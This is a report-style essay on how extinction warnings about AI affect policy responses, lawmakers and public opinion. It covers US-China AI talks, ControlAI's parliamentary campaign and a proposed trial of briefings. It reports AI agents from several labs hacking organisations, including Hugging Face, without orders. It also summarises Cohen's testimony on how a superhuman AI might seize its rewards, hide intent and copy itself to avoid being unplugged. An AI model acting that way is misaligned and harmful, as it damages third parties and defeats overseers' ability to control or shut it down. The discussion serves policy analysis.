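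In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The commission's main concern was competition with China, and it did not argue from extinction, though its recommendation resembles what Samin feared. Extinction warnings may have influenced it indirectly. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on aligning superintelligence at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that the United States had to build it before China. Nobody has shown that his essay led to the recommendation, and the commission, whose job is to monitor China, would hardly have needed it to recommend a race.

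### American and Chinese responses in 2026

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Later that month, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

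Trump's refusal is a poor example of a warning that encouraged a race, because he didn't believe the warning. His administration hasn't consistently treated AI as a decisive weapon either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

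Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reasoning is closer to what Samin feared. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called American labs at the frontier the best defence against them. He ignored the July attack, which came from an American lab's agents. His reason to race was the near-term danger of hostile use, not extinction. The day after the White House signed a safety accord with the AI companies, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, though the war in Ukraine had already given armies plenty of reason to want both.

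Other responses favour caution. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their cyber risks. In the AI Responsibility Accord, which followed on 29 September, executives of six companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord fits on one page and seems to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out.

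The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and in October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to keep America ahead in it. It also told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December its members agreed on deadlines with the companies that had signed the accord. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines add detail to the accord but don't make it any more binding.

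Talks with China also went further than Trump had led people to expect. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports. The two governments then agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

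Earlier that day, Trump had told other leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports the phrase as "robust regulation", which would extend his opposition to strict American laws. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of trillions of dollars.

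A government can evidently race and negotiate at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to talk. Chan considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A hotline helps after an accident, and keeping humans involved in military decisions limits how armies use AI, but neither measure gives the US or China much reason to expect the other to stop building it.

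Warnings don't deserve all the credit for this, or the blame for the parts that look like racing. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents gave both governments something concrete to discuss. New American limits on China's remote access to chips came during a political scandal. Congress is acting partly because Democrats won both chambers in November. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a frontier AI bill to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build AI. A new cross-party House caucus wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

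So far, the response in 2026 gives little evidence that extinction warnings started a race. Officials who wanted to race mostly cited China, and warnings about Chinese hackers gave them another reason.

### Overclaiming and credibility

Samin's third worry is about campaigners who make claims outside their expertise. One group wrote on its website that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack literally everything and shut down the internet, and that society would collapse. Samin isn't a security expert, but he listed possible objections. The people training a model could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had access to it. Companies can search their own private code directly, whereas attackers have to probe it from outside. Most attackers also have little reason to shut down the internet. Samin contacted the group, which made some changes.

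An error like this can discredit claims that don't depend on it. If a legislator asks a trusted security expert about the page and the expert calls it nonsense, the legislator may also dismiss the group's argument about losing control of AI. Samin advises people who don't understand a danger in detail to say how sure they are and refer their audience to experts.

The page has looked less absurd since the July attack, although nobody directed those agents to attack and the internet survived. People would probably raise many of the same objections to Samin's own view of what AI hackers could do. A campaigner doesn't need to take a position on hacking to argue that nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

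Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. In November 2014, Musk wrote in an online comment, which he soon deleted, that the "risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. He added that he wasn't crying wolf. By November 2024, no general AI had done anything that most people would call seriously dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face came about 20 months later. The comment failed as a prediction. If Musk meant only to describe a risk, no outcome could have proved him wrong, because he gave no probability and didn't define "seriously dangerous".

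The other warning came from OpenAI, which withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released the model nine months later, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was a false alarm, though people did use later models in the ways OpenAI had feared. OpenAI had admitted that it was unsure about withholding the model, but many outlets ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Campaigners can therefore face ridicule even if they warn about misuse and leave out extinction.

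A stated probability needs a different test. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% a year, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Three years pass without a catastrophe. The campaigner's figure gave that outcome a chance of about 86%, and the sceptic's gave it 99.7%. The listener should now believe the campaigner with a probability of

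0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.997) ≈ 46%

Three years without a catastrophe should barely reduce the listener's confidence in the campaigner. If the campaigner had instead put the chance of catastrophe at 50% a year, the chance of three years without one would have been only 12.5%, and the listener's confidence should fall to about 11%. "It hasn't happened yet" is therefore a much stronger reply to someone who was sure it would happen soon than to someone who gave a low annual probability.

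Another problem with forecasts of extinction is that people can only see them fail, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. Campaigners can partly avoid this by predicting earlier signs of danger, such as AI agents escaping from a company's test environment by a certain year.

There is little direct evidence on how much false alarms about AI reduce trust. Tornado warnings offer a rough comparison. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill more people in places where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. However, people in those places can compare many warnings with the weather that followed, whereas few voters track AI warnings this way.

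Some listeners would dismiss even a careful warning. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", even though AI companies themselves had reported that their agents were hacking other organisations.

### Warnings that serve other interests

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. David Sacks later made the same charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan. Regulation can favor large companies because they can more easily afford to comply. An audit that costs $20 million would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million.

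Regulation can help incumbents even when its advocates don't intend it to. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the EU's data protection law. In the week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Google gained market share, even though many privacy campaigners had criticized it.

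Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that doesn't require anyone to be insincere. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Fear of superintelligence, they argue, leads governments towards restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. Such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on a few models, whose flaws then affect everyone at once. They would rather make society more resilient through incident reporting, better defences, more expertise in government and open competition.

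If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI will develop, extinction warnings push governments into accepting a real concentration of power to prevent an unlikely disaster. The July attack partly supports their view, since OpenAI responded mostly with ordinary security engineering. But slow adoption across the economy gives little protection if the danger arises inside an AI company, where models already write most of the code. Ordinary controls may also fail against a system that can plan better than the people operating those controls.

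The companies' behaviour only partly fits the charge of regulatory capture. Altman and the head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, but OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047 the next year. Companies that wanted a strict law to keep out rivals would have had reason to support the bill, although it would have burdened them too. The accord of September 2026 suggests another kind of capture, in which large companies help write rules too weak to constrain them. Campaigners who worry only about rules that exclude small companies could easily miss this.

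Governments may also use the warning for their own ends. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) reproduces a letter in which advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework behind his June order, which gives the government priority access to frontier models through a confidential process. Early access lets officials look for dangers, but it also lets them use a new model before anyone else, and outsiders can't tell which they are doing if the terms are secret. In China, "human control" can also mean political control over what AI produces, because the rules for generative AI already require its output to uphold core socialist values.

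None of these motives settles whether the danger is real. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came to support limits on them in the 1980s, probably in part because it expected to sell substitutes, but the ozone layer was still thinning. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, long before anyone could profit from saying so, that the first ultraintelligent machine would need to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Sceptics have interests too. Trump worries about trillions of dollars of value, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

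A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should count as evidence. If a chief executive would give the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence of danger, and listeners should look at test results and incidents instead. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and warned that uncontrolled AI could end the world, Sacks and others said he had coordinated with nonprofits. Coxon denied it. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, write that Republicans see those groups as hostile to the industry because they focus on existential risk and support government controls. Some of that perception comes from talking explicitly about existential risk, and careful wording won't remove it.

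Campaigners can do more to reduce the risk of capture when they design the policy. They can limit expensive duties to the largest developers, ask for published standards, and have models judged by people whom neither the companies nor the security services control.

### What a campaign can check beforehand

Samin recommends a premortem, in which a group imagines that its campaign has already done harm and works out how that happened. The group can ask who else will hear the message, what they could do with it, and which parts an expert would dispute. Here is how this might work for four invented slogans:

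| Slogan | Who else may hear it | What they could do with it | What an expert might dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be able to hack anything | Intelligence agencies | Pay for offensive hacking systems | That defenders would gain less from AI than attackers |
| Whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world | Rival governments and ambitious founders | Try to build it first | That the winner could control it |
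| AI will kill everyone by 2030 | Opponents, in 2031 | Quote it against every later warning | The date and the certainty |
| Only licensed companies should train powerful AI | The largest developers | Lobby for licence terms that shut out rivals | Where "powerful" begins |

All four would sound better if they were less forceful, but only the third mentions extinction, and its main fault is the false precision of its date. A group could drop the date and still warn that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, and that a government that won the race wouldn't know either. An intelligence agency would then have much less reason to want such an AI. This warning still won't persuade officials who are sure that a rival will build superintelligence regardless, so the group also has to explain how both countries could stop and check on each other.

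A group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals together, with verification. If campaigners for an AI freeze leave out China, they make it easy for Trump to reply that the United States would lose.

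## How do lawmakers respond when they are told about extinction risk?

Many campaigners don't mention extinction in meetings with politicians because they expect it to end the conversation. But a commenter on Samin's post argues that when policymakers want to understand the problem and turn to an expert, downplaying existential risk makes them "less worried and more dismissive". The commenter's only evidence is that Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, told the House of Commons in January 2023 that AI might kill everyone.

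The claim that blunt warnings about extinction work better than milder messages is about how the same lawmaker would have reacted to each. Nearly all the evidence comes from lawmakers who heard the blunt warning, so it can show that mentioning extinction doesn't always end the conversation, but not that a milder message would have gone worse.

### Michael Cohen's testimony

Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning there, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT was released (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked Cohen about the risks of AI to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. He answered that superhuman AI posed a different class of risk, because it "could kill everyone".

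He explained this by comparing AI to animals. A dog that gets treats for good behaviour learns to behave well, unless it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably take the treats by force. Developers also train AI by rewarding it, so a system strong enough to seize control of its own rewards might do so. It would then use as much energy as it could to keep that control, leaving none for people.

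Crouch said he had implied that nothing could be done. When he told her that regulation could prevent it, she replied "Thank goodness" and asked how to design the rules. Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen said that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and changed the subject. A third MP, Aaron Bell, compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe, but then asked serious questions about how likely the danger was and whether global regulation could work. Osborne told him that the bleak scenario was realistic.

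The three lawmakers seem to have kept listening when told about extinction risk, although the MP who had worked on AI policy the longest was the most dismissive.

That August, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), which sets out twelve challenges, with bias first and the "existential challenge" last, after copyright and jobs. The MPs quoted Cohen's comparison of superintelligence to a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that kills everyone if pressed. He had told them that if every country understood that, there would be no space race to reach the button. But they also quoted a journalist's remark that what sounds like bad science fiction may be exactly that. Elsewhere they warned readers not to think of AI as creating sentient machines that can improve themselves and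 make independent decisions.

The MPs first wanted a tightly focused AI bill in the government's next legislative programme. In their final report, in May 2024, they asked only that the next government be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Silicon UK reported that a House of Lords committee had meanwhile decided that some of the "apocalyptic" warnings were exaggerated and that Britain might miss an AI goldrush.

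Cohen evidently got his point into an official report without being dismissed as a crank. His influence is much harder to judge. Between his testimony and the interim report, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, and the heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction. The committee cited that statement, along with similar warnings from two government advisers, so it might have added an existential challenge to its list even without Cohen's testimony.

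### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has given blunt warnings to far more politicians. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and invite the politician to support a public statement. The most detailed account is an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

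ControlAI says it began cold outreach in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three full-time staff for this work. Only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had then signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Ninety-three came from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed.

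In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads the briefings, counts 140 introductory ones up to February 2026. She spoke to the politicians themselves in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because each had to take a position that almost no colleague had taken. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to other members, and meetings became easier to get.

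Before the campaign had any momentum, she and her colleagues showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, who all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". They knew Parliament well, but they were wrong. This is perhaps the campaign's most useful result, because a campaigner who believed them would have dropped the word and never learned that parliamentarians would sign.

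The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says specialised AI boosts "growth, innovation, and public services", whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It adds that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

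A politician can sign this text without believing that AI might kill everyone, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. The request is also moderate. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep its promise. The text also promises growth, which reassures politicians who worry about looking hostile to technology. The campaign therefore tested a blunt conversation followed by a fairly gentle text, and nobody can tell from a signature whether extinction, national security or growth persuaded the signer.

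ControlAI later asked for more. On 11 September 2026 it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Signing the letter meant opposing the government's position, which is better evidence of conviction than asking the government to keep a promise. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, so the signatories may have been responding partly to the attack rather than only to what they had been told about extinction risk.

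### From signatures to legislation

In January 2026, peers raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one about an international moratorium. Some also began to argue for a moratorium themselves. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute on AI that escapes human control, and argues that an arms race would endanger the countries leading it.

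In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI model in an emergency that was reasonably likely to cause severe, large-scale harm, such as widespread disruption to critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

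Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or evading the relevant human authorities, so an MP could vote for it on security grounds alone. In November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake prepared to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, which Davies (2026) describes as the first in the Commons in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

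The campaign hasn't yet produced a law. The government opposes Sobel's bill and has rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that bills from individual MPs rarely pass. MPs mostly use them to put pressure on ministers.

### How much do the signatures prove?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this, but nearly all their data on the campaign also come from ControlAI.

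Their ranking depends on the start date used for the campaign and on which parliamentarians are counted. García Martínez says she and her colleagues began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, but did so systematically only from November. Counting from September makes the recruitment rate noticeably lower. Counting only MPs, whose support is most useful for passing a law, changes the result much more.

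| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from December 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, from September 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 20 months | 75 |
| ControlAI, MPs only, from December 2024 | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature), all supporters | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
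| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as the climate campaign Zero Hour, and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge, which campaigned for an EU referendum. That is still impressive, because few MPs had heard of superintelligence, whereas climate change was already a mainstream concern and most of the public already wanted a referendum. The comparison shows that an extinction warning can compete with ordinary causes for MPs' support, but it doesn't show that the warning is more effective.

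The 48.5% rate may also not apply to politicians in general, because those who accept a meeting about superintelligence from an organisation they have never heard of are probably more curious about it than those who ignore the email. If all 160 meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 signatories would have had to sign in some other way, for example by email or before the meeting. Some of them may have been following colleagues they trusted, in which case their signatures are weak evidence of how they would react to the argument.

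Most supporters are also backbenchers or peers. Ministers, who control what gets into law, have to defend government policy in public. They also hear mostly from the industry. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, they held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and other proponents of the technology, and roughly one with ControlAI.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that ControlAI gave no politicians a milder briefing for comparison. Without one, we can't tell whether mentioning extinction raised or lowered the 48.5% support rate. A talk about fraud and bioweapons might have won over 70% of the same politicians, or only 20%.

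### North America, Germany and Soares's meetings

The figures from ControlAI's newer campaigns mostly measure access to lawmakers. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about the same time. lgonza and the co-author also mention briefings in Germany but don't say how many. They report no conversion rate for any of these countries, so nobody can compare the results with Britain's.

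Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writes that ControlAI has shared a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence with congressional offices in both parties. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Its text includes extinction risk, defining superintelligence partly as AI that can destroy or disempower humanity. Both versions are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). When Sanders introduced his, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since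 won both chambers, but President Trump could veto it.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who urges campaigners to speak with courage, has written about his meetings with elected officials and their staff. He reports that they take extinction risk more seriously when he presents it as a sensible concern than when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. He also describes officials who were already worried but feared they would sound crazy if they admitted it.

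This account comes from an advocate who chose which meetings to recount, and the people he met were willing to see him. An official who found him ridiculous might have been too polite to show it. But if he is right that many officials hide the same worry from one another, that would explain why ControlAI's first signatures were much harder to get than later ones, since each public supporter would reassure the next that the idea was respectable. A campaigner who downplays the danger to sound respectable would then be helping to keep worried officials quiet.

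### Experiments and surveys

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff came closest to testing this properly. In 2021 they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some expert information, and others a plainer message about the think tank. They then measured whether anyone engaged with the email, such as by clicking a link. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%.

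These are relative increases, and few people click on links in unsolicited email. If 6% of offices had clicked on the plain message, about 8.0% would have clicked on the story and 7.7% on the expert information. Both did better than the plain message, but with some 2,400 offices in each group, the small gap between the story and the expert information could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that campaigners should prefer stories to facts.

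The emails also presented AI as either an ethical issue or a matter of economic and technological competition, never as an extinction risk. In 2021, hardly any legislators had used a chatbot. A click is a very early sign of interest, and an email with "extinction" in its subject line might get more clicks than any of these because readers wanted to joke about it with colleagues.

Surveys tell us even less about how lawmakers respond to particular messages, but they do show which lawmakers might be receptive. One survey of 129 state legislators examined how far attitudes to AI follow party lines. With a sample that small, the parties would have to differ by more than about 17 percentage points for us to confidently rule out chance, even if half the legislators were Democrats and half were Republicans. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats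 supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans, but Republican support grew into a majority between the two surveys.

In Britain, García Martínez found that Labour and Conservative politicians mostly reacted alike, though she had expected them to differ. Seniority, a background in computer science, or a child who worked in technology affected a meeting more than party did. But she met only politicians who had agreed to see her, and British parties had not yet fought an election over AI.

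The shift that Hatz and colleagues measured among Republicans followed the release of ChatGPT. If a product launch can change officials' views that much in a year, an advocate who started talking about extinction in early 2023 could easily have credited their own advocacy with a change caused by the launch.

### How the incidents of 2026 changed lawmakers' attention

The July attack on Hugging Face was a much larger warning shot. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. Lawmakers who had never met anyone from MIRI or ControlAI could now read in the news about AI escaping human control.

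ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that early in September, ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties cited the escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. Sanders's office also cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify his bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister about unsafe development of superintelligence and argued that governments had to step in whether or not the industry's warnings were genuine.

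But several of these lawmakers had started work before July.

| Action | What came before the July attack | What the incidents seem to have added |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July | A discussion draft from 4 June | Probably little, as the text was largely ready |
| Sobel's bill, 8 September | His amendment NC12 in March | A recent example of AI evading its controllers |
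| Appeal by ten House members, September | Bills already waiting in Congress | The stated reason for urgency |
| Sanders's bill, 23 September | His call in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres | The stated reason for the bill |

Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act is the most likely to influence federal law. It would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Its safety rules grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released in June, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Those rules therefore did not originate as a response to the attack, even though the House received the bill within two weeks of it. The incidents had drawn lawmakers' attention, but Saxena found that none of the bills from the June draft had reached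 the House floor by mid-September.

Samin had doubted that governments would learn the right lesson from a warning shot alone, but many lawmakers did understand that the agents had acted without orders. He may have been too pessimistic, or he may have been right that the danger needed to be explained in advance, since ControlAI and others had spent more than a year doing that. Sobel was already prepared, having supported the campaign and drafted an amendment on AI emergencies.

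The incidents make before-and-after comparisons of messages almost worthless. For example, a group might brief legislators about fraud until June and persuade 30% of them to support its bill, then switch to extinction in August and persuade 50%. If a fraud briefing would also have persuaded 50% in August, because legislators had just read about the Hugging Face incident, the new message made no difference. If a fraud briefing would have persuaded 60%, the new message reduced the group's support below what it would have been, even though support rose after the switch.

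A legislator who signs a statement in December may be responding to any of several recent events, which could mislead an advocacy group about why they signed. Miotti thinks Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic in September did much to get lawmakers' attention. The heads of the leading labs called for slower progress the same month. In a later exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that a cyberattack using AI tools forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in late November, and that the prime minister himself now fears AI could outrun human control.

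### A trial that would settle the claim

A fair test would give different briefings to similar lawmakers at the same time. US state legislatures are the best place for it, because they have more than 7,000 members and Schiff and Schiff have shown that researchers can run an experiment there.

The organisers would send every office the same neutral invitation to a briefing on the risks of advanced AI, and assign a message at random only after the office accepted. Curious legislators would then be equally common in every group. (A separate email experiment could test whether the word "extinction" in an invitation puts people off.) There would be three versions of the briefing:

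- **Near-term:** the speaker covers fraud, job losses and misuse, and doesn't raise extinction.
- **Downplayed:** the speaker covers the same harms, then mentions extinction as a remote possibility that shouldn't drive policy.
- **Explicit:** the speaker covers the same harms more briefly and presents extinction as the main reason to act.

The comment under Samin's post is about experts who downplay the danger, so comparing the downplayed and explicit versions is the most direct way to test its claim. The near-term version would show whether leaving out extinction has the same effect as downplaying it.

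The organisers should not mislead legislators for the sake of an experiment, so they could recruit experts who sincerely hold each view and would answer questions honestly. Several experts would present each message, so that the result wouldn't depend on one speaker's charm. After the first follow-up, all the legislators would receive the full range of expert opinion.

The policy request has to be the same in all three groups. If the explicit speakers asked for a ban and the near-term speakers asked for incident reporting, a difference in support might come from the request rather than the reason given for it. A suitable bill would combine incident reporting with a power to halt training when a model fails a safety test. Fraud alone hardly justifies the power to halt training, so the trial would also show whether legislators who never hear about extinction are willing to give up that power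 in negotiations.

The study would need to measure whether legislators become less worried separately from whether they become more dismissive. A week after the briefing, interviewers who don't know which version each legislator heard would ask how worried the legislator is about AI and how credible the speaker seemed. They would also offer another meeting, since accepting one takes more of a busy person's time than giving a kind answer. Over the following year, the researchers would record who sponsored the bill, who spoke about it and how everyone voted.

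The number of meetings depends on how small a difference the trial has to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of legislators who support the bill after two of the briefings, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The table's last column assumes each adviser meets legislators as quickly as ControlAI's one adviser in Canada did.

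| Support after two of the briefings | Legislators in each group | Total for three groups | Months of work for one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 91 | 273 | 25 |
| 50% and 35% | 167 | 501 | 45 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 1,155 | 104 |

Ten advisers could detect a ten-point difference in less than a year. A smaller trial would still be worth running, because the comment's confident tone implies a difference of about 20 points, which would take less data to detect.

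Legislators talk to each other, however, so someone who hears the near-term briefing may also learn what was in the explicit one, which would make the groups more alike. Giving every participant in a chamber the same version would reduce this problem but require more meetings. If ten legislators took part in each chamber and their answers had a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many people, or about 730 in total, to detect a 15-point difference.

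The organisers would also have to plan for another incident like the Hugging Face one. They could match chambers in groups of three and schedule all three versions in the same weeks, so that a new incident would affect every group about equally. With enough meetings before and after the incident, they could learn whether an explicit warning works better once people have seen something go wrong.

The commenter would be right if legislators who heard the downplayed version were less worried, found the speaker less credible and were more likely to refuse a second meeting than those who heard the explicit one. If they were less worried but found the speaker equally credible, the results would support only half the claim. If the explicit briefing frightened legislators but won fewer sponsors for the bill, campaigners would face a harder choice between conveying the danger and getting the bill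 passed.

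## How does the public respond to extinction warnings compared with nearer harms?

Warnings about extinction from AI make people more worried about it, but they seem to do worse than warnings about nearer harms at getting people to act. Researchers have tested messages about AI on tens of thousands of voters, and the results seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Some asked people how likely a catastrophe is, and others asked how worried they are, whether they want the government to step in, or whether they would sign a petition.

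### How likely people think extinction is

Few people think of AI when asked what might cause human extinction. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%.

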